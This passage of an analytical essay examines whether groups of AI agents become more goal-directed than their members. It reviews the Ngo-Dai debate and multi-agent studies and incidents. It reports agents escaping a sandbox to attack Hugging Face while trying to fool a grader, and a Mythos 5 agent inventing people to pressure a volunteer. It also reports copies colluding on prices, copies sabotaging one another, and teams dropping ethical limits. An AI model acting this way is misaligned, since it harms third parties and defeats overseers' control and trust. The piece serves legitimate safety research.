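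This is hard to reconcile with Ngo's 2020 claim about specialists. The argument about copies works because every copy has the original's goals, but specialists have no original. In the shipping group, the forecaster has no goals that could conflict with anybody's, so it would pass a test of whether it was working against its owners. The planner and the monitor would pass too, even though the group could still set out to control the ports.

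Ngo could reply that an aligned AI does more than avoid working against people. A forecaster that cared about what its owners really wanted would warn them when it saw a plan to buy every port on a coast. This reply is fair and fits his definition of a collective AGI, whose members are intelligent enough to understand the whole business. But it depends on the members seeing enough of the plan to object. It also demands more of the single-AI solution, because developers would have to give even a narrow forecaster good aims, even though a forecaster with no aims would seem safer.

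Ngo's advice to solve the single case first still holds if the "single system" can be a group. Researchers would then test and correct the connected AIs as a unit. This is difficult because rewarding the group for its results can reinforce the wrong behavior in individual members.

The advice is weaker still for AIs that train together. *Eight claims* argues that standard safety techniques won't work in such training. Most of these techniques rely on designing a safe reward, but AIs that compete and cooperate can learn skills and motives that the reward doesn't specify. Ngo compares this to evolution, which selected humans only for genetic fitness but also produced language. Later training on real-world tasks might not remove dangerous motives that developed while the AIs trained together for a long time.

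### Danger without agency

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, questioned whether agency matters as much as Ngo supposes. In the comments on *AGIs as collectives*, he asked what Ngo meant by calling one kind of AGI "safer" than another. Ngo replied that the main arguments for expecting danger from an AGI depend on it having certain properties, such as agency and unbounded goals. He considered an AGI with less of these properties safer because the arguments apply to it less. He recognised that risk might not fall steadily with agency, or might start to fall only once agency drops below some threshold, but thought the concept of agency was still too vague for anyone to say.

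Dai disagreed because he saw many separate routes to a bad future. He thought that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe and that the few designs that are both safe and feasible may well be agentic, so it makes no sense to call an AGI safer just because it is less agentic. Besides extinction, he worried that people might survive with corrupted values, or with control over only a tiny part of what they could have had.

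Ngo answered that whoever proposes a way for the world to end has the burden of proof. He said that arguments about the future usually fail, and he thought most of Dai's had not received even one blog post of serious criticism. In his view, they seemed more credible than they were because they appeared alongside a few arguments that people had examined closely. He imagined someone a thousand years ago warning that the corruption of honour was an existential risk. He said people today need concepts clear enough to show that they aren't making the same kind of mistake.

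Dai thought the burden of proof lay with the other side. He argued that civilisation's capacity to harm itself has grown with its power, as the world wars and the risk of nuclear war show, and that superhuman AI will be more powerful than any earlier technology. He compared Ngo to someone who, before the nuclear age, worried only about bombs that might ignite the atmosphere because nobody had worked out the other dangers in as much detail.

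Ngo has the stronger position on method, since a long list of sketchy arguments can look stronger than it is. But his standard also counts against his own claim about groups, which he argues in a few paragraphs with several steps unstated. He had also already accepted part of Dai's conclusion by the time he finished the September report. In the discussion of the European conquest, Kokotajlo argued that the conquerors didn't need vast ambitions to do terrible things, because they had complete power over people they cared little about and even a small gain was reason enough. He compared this to factory farming, which exists because shoppers would rather pay $4 than $7 for a pound of beef. Ngo said he agreed and planned to revise the draft to allow for this.

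If harm can come about this way, the shipping group could ruin a coastal town without any plan to gain control, because no member gives weight to the people who live there. Agency would still affect whether people could stop it. A merely indifferent group might stop when its owners told it to, whereas a goal-directed one would have a reason to prevent them from interfering.

Dai's other argument, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), is that AIs might work together better than people do. Companies stop growing partly because coordinating their staff becomes too costly. In a summary of the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that these costs grow faster than the workforce. For example, if every pair of employees has to coordinate, ten people form 45 pairs, but 1,000 people form 499,500. Even without explicit utility functions, copies of an AGI that all serve the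 same person would avoid much of this cost, and could profitably run a far larger share of the economy than any company does now.

When Dai raised this argument again in 2020, Ngo gave several reasons to doubt it. He expected AGIs to differ so much in intelligence that coordination costs would seldom decide who won. People worried about safety would object to handing all their resources to one AGI, because they couldn't be sure it was aligned. If every copy obeyed the same person, that person would become a dictator, and it would be hard to persuade others to accept this. Aligned AGIs would also create so much wealth that economic competition might not be very strong, although military competition could be.

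Ngo's point about intelligence partly weakens his own case. If one AGI were much more capable than its rivals, its owner would have a strong reason to run as many copies as possible, and those copies would form the large, well-coordinated group that Dai describes. Ngo's political objections are stronger, but they apply to an open transfer of power, and a company that added copies one department at a time might never have to ask anyone to accept a dictator.

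Ngo argued in May 2020 that a collective would be less agentic than an equally intelligent single AGI. Easy coordination would also weaken this argument, since copies that serve one person would have much less to disagree about.

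## What groups of AI agents have done since 2025

Ngo had no collective AGIs to observe in 2020. Companies now run groups of AI agents, AIs that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Researchers have begun to compare these groups with their individual members, and a few groups have done things nobody asked them to do.

### Two newer versions of the claim

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "emergent agency" among seven factors that make groups of AIs risky. Emergent agency means that a group can have abilities or goals that none of its parts has alone. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, but a colony can, and treating the mound as the colony's goal helps predict its behavior. Similarly, a group of moderation bots might steadily shift the politics of a social network's users, even though each bot only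 filters posts or tries to keep people reading.

They also cite a real case of a forecaster linked to a planner, as in the shipping example. In one common method of training AIs by reward, an "actor" that chooses only its next step learns from a "critic" that only estimates how well things will turn out. Together they can plan far ahead. But developers train the two together on one reward, so by Ngo's definition they are modules of a single AI.

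Hammond and colleagues use Dennett's predictive test for goals, which is easier to pass than Ngo's. The group of moderation bots could pass it without considering any plans. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example, even by this standard, of collective agency among advanced AIs such as those built on language models.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, is mainly about ability. It suggests that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find company filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator assigned the work and wrote up the results. The argument relies partly on gaps in what single models could do in December 2025, when most could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Models have since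 improved a lot. The paper's economic argument, that companies will keep using many different agents because a cheap specialist is often good enough, has held up better.

The members in Ngo's argument are already generally intelligent but lack goal-directedness. A patchwork AGI would instead be made up of agents that lack general intelligence, and the group could gain that intelligence without gaining a goal. The DeepMind researchers say that a group agent may have motivations distinct from its members', but they would recognise a patchwork AGI mostly by which tasks the network can solve and how closely its agents work together.

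A direct test of Ngo's claim would need AIs that are weakly goal-directed when examined alone, and a group of them that is more goal-directed when examined the same way. None of the studies and incidents below meets the first condition, but several are relevant to particular steps of the argument.

### Do groups behave in ways their members do not?

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to a single AI and to teams built from the same model. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal and were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. Copies of the model took roles such as research director, cost analyst and intern, and emailed one another. The other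 two tasks used a software team with a project manager and several coders. One task was to recommend news articles when false stories attracted the most views, and the other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

On average, the teams did better than the single AI on the business goals and worse on ethics. The proposals' ethics score measured how well they fitted principles that Anthropic has published for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because the single agent refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found a gap.

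Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the division of work. Agents that concentrated on one part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole task. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Adding reviewers did not close the gap.

This is good evidence that dividing up a task can remove the restraint a single agent would show, a possibility the shipping example raised. It is weaker evidence that the team was more goal-directed. A team that breaks moral rules to get results looks more consequentialist in Ngo's sense, but perhaps no member ever compared the profit with the harm. The client also supplied the goal, and the members weren't weakly goal-directed. They had narrow roles, but they were copies of a model that could handle the whole task alone.

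Groups can also lack abilities that their members have. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of a Claude model discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each copy also had private facts that together favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Connecting a good forecaster to a good planner may therefore achieve little if the planner gives the forecasts too little weight.

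In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight copies of a model sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still colluded by matching the prices on a public list to the penny. Nobody had asked for high prices across the market, and no seller could have kept them high alone. But every seller was already pursuing profit within the game, so the experiment shows goal-directed agents finding a shared way to achieve their separate goals.

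Copies can also act alike without coordinating. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. In a test with a shared job queue, copies that had no other way to coordinate sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This similarity supports Ngo's view that the original is a good guide to its copies. It also means an observer could mistake similarity among agents for coherence.

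### Do groups hold to one goal?

A shared goal is not enough to make a group coherent. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 copies of a model to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work. Putting one agent in charge as "CEO" made little difference, and all the games were bad. The agents were already capable and the operator gave them their goal, so the experiment tests coordination rather than how agency arises.

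Groups do better on work that divides easily. Anthropic told 45 copies of Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 software projects and gave them a forum for sharing ideas. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the group used about four times as much computation, and roughly half the flaws it found were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the places that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same computation. The copies also built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaw, although they had started with identical instructions. A group of copies can therefore become more like Ngo's group of specialists.

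Copies can also end up with different goals. In a third experiment, Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model in which it asked three copies to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or didn't end at all. Ngo expected copies to largely share goals, but one line in an operator's instructions was enough to make these copies work against each other.

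Some copies of Mythos 5 settled the dispute by testing which version of the program performed best. The agent working in the Rust language tried to pick measures that would favour Rust. The losers accepted the result even though it meant abandoning their instructions. This resembles the agreed procedures in Ngo's later work on coalitions. The agents began with conflicting goals and ended with a single plan, but they were clearly goal-directed from the start.

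The largest example of a group with a common aim arose by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the account of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI.

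According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out the answers the test expected, but they believed a grader would also check how they got them. For about four days, they looked for a way to fool this check. OpenAI was not running it, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

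The group changed its plans several times during those days but kept much the same aim. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computation left. The newcomer then directed hundreds of others. Agents claimed ownership of projects, asked each other to wait and vetoed proposals. Some ran experiments to help the rest, even though doing so would probably ruin their own attempt at the test. Recruiters pressed reluctant agents to keep their promises. Unlike the thousand delivery AIs, these agents had improvised ways to settle on a plan and hold members to it.

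The agents were still far from forming a single mind. OpenAI reports that they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Work on the attack fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs ended at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators. METR used AI agents to read most of the transcripts and warns that these readers may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

Agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI wiped an earlier one, which Anderson sees as a sign of persistence. But the wipe removed all the old messages, and the agent that started the main new board worked out how while stuck on its own task. The board's return is therefore stronger evidence about the model than about a goal the group had kept. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which agents learned to delegate work to one another. If so, the incident supports Ngo's view that members' experience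 of cooperation during training matters a great deal, even when developers later try to keep them apart.

### Where did the goals come from?

OpenAI gave each agent the goal of passing its test. OpenAI's account of what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face emphasises solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks most wanted to learn how the grader worked. METR had an AI label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

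| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

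The first two reasons lead back to the operator's goal. The third looks more like instrumental convergence in a group. OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and login details because these might be useful to the "collective". Hammond and colleagues had warned that seeking power could be useful to a group even when it was no use to an individual member. In this case, however, the members wrote the group's aims in their own reasoning, so the aims did not exist only at the level of the group.

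The group's goal was also larger than each agent's original goal. Each agent had to pass one test, but the group wanted a method that would work for hundreds. The goal grew partly because agents adopted one another's goals. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents resisted. Some left, one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Before these details were public, Anderson had written that there was no evidence that any agent had tried to stop the group.

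None of this shows a goal-directed group forming from weakly goal-directed members. The agents from the main model could plan, adapt and keep trying for days at a task they believed to be impossible. They already had most of Ngo's traits, and joining the group most clearly extended their scale. The set-up also mattered. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Someone who examined a member only in that setting could badly underestimate what it would do in another.

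The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running the test in which a second incident occurred that month. AISI's *Incident Report* says that a single agent, running Mythos 5, invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, which the volunteer refused to do. Anderson overstates the role of the group, describing Anthropic's agents as coordinating while they pressured the volunteer. Separately, one agent left public offers to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In all, AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Copies of Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had set the goal, which was to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The main agent pursued it with persistence and deceit, so it was not weakly goal-directed, and it was dangerous without a group.

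The third case is structured most like the shipping example. According to Anderson, a hacking group called GTG-1002 used copies of Claude for an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Each copy handled a small part of the work that looked harmless on its own. A copy in such a role might seem only weakly goal-directed, although the model behind it was capable of much more. But the campaign's goal came from the hackers, who were also part of the system that pursued it.

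Anderson expects groups that escape control to become more ambitious than the agents in them. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they have more reason to recruit others. Ambitious goals may also spread more easily within a group, and the groups that survive attempts to shut them down will tend to be the most persistent. Anderson admits the evidence is mixed, since the agents in the OpenAI incident never aimed at much more than passing their tests.

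The spread of goals within a group is more relevant to Ngo's claim than recruitment, which starts with members that already have large goals. A group could acquire a larger goal if just one member picked it up and the others adopted it. Little persuasion can be enough, as with the agent that changed its mind after a stranger told it to go ahead.
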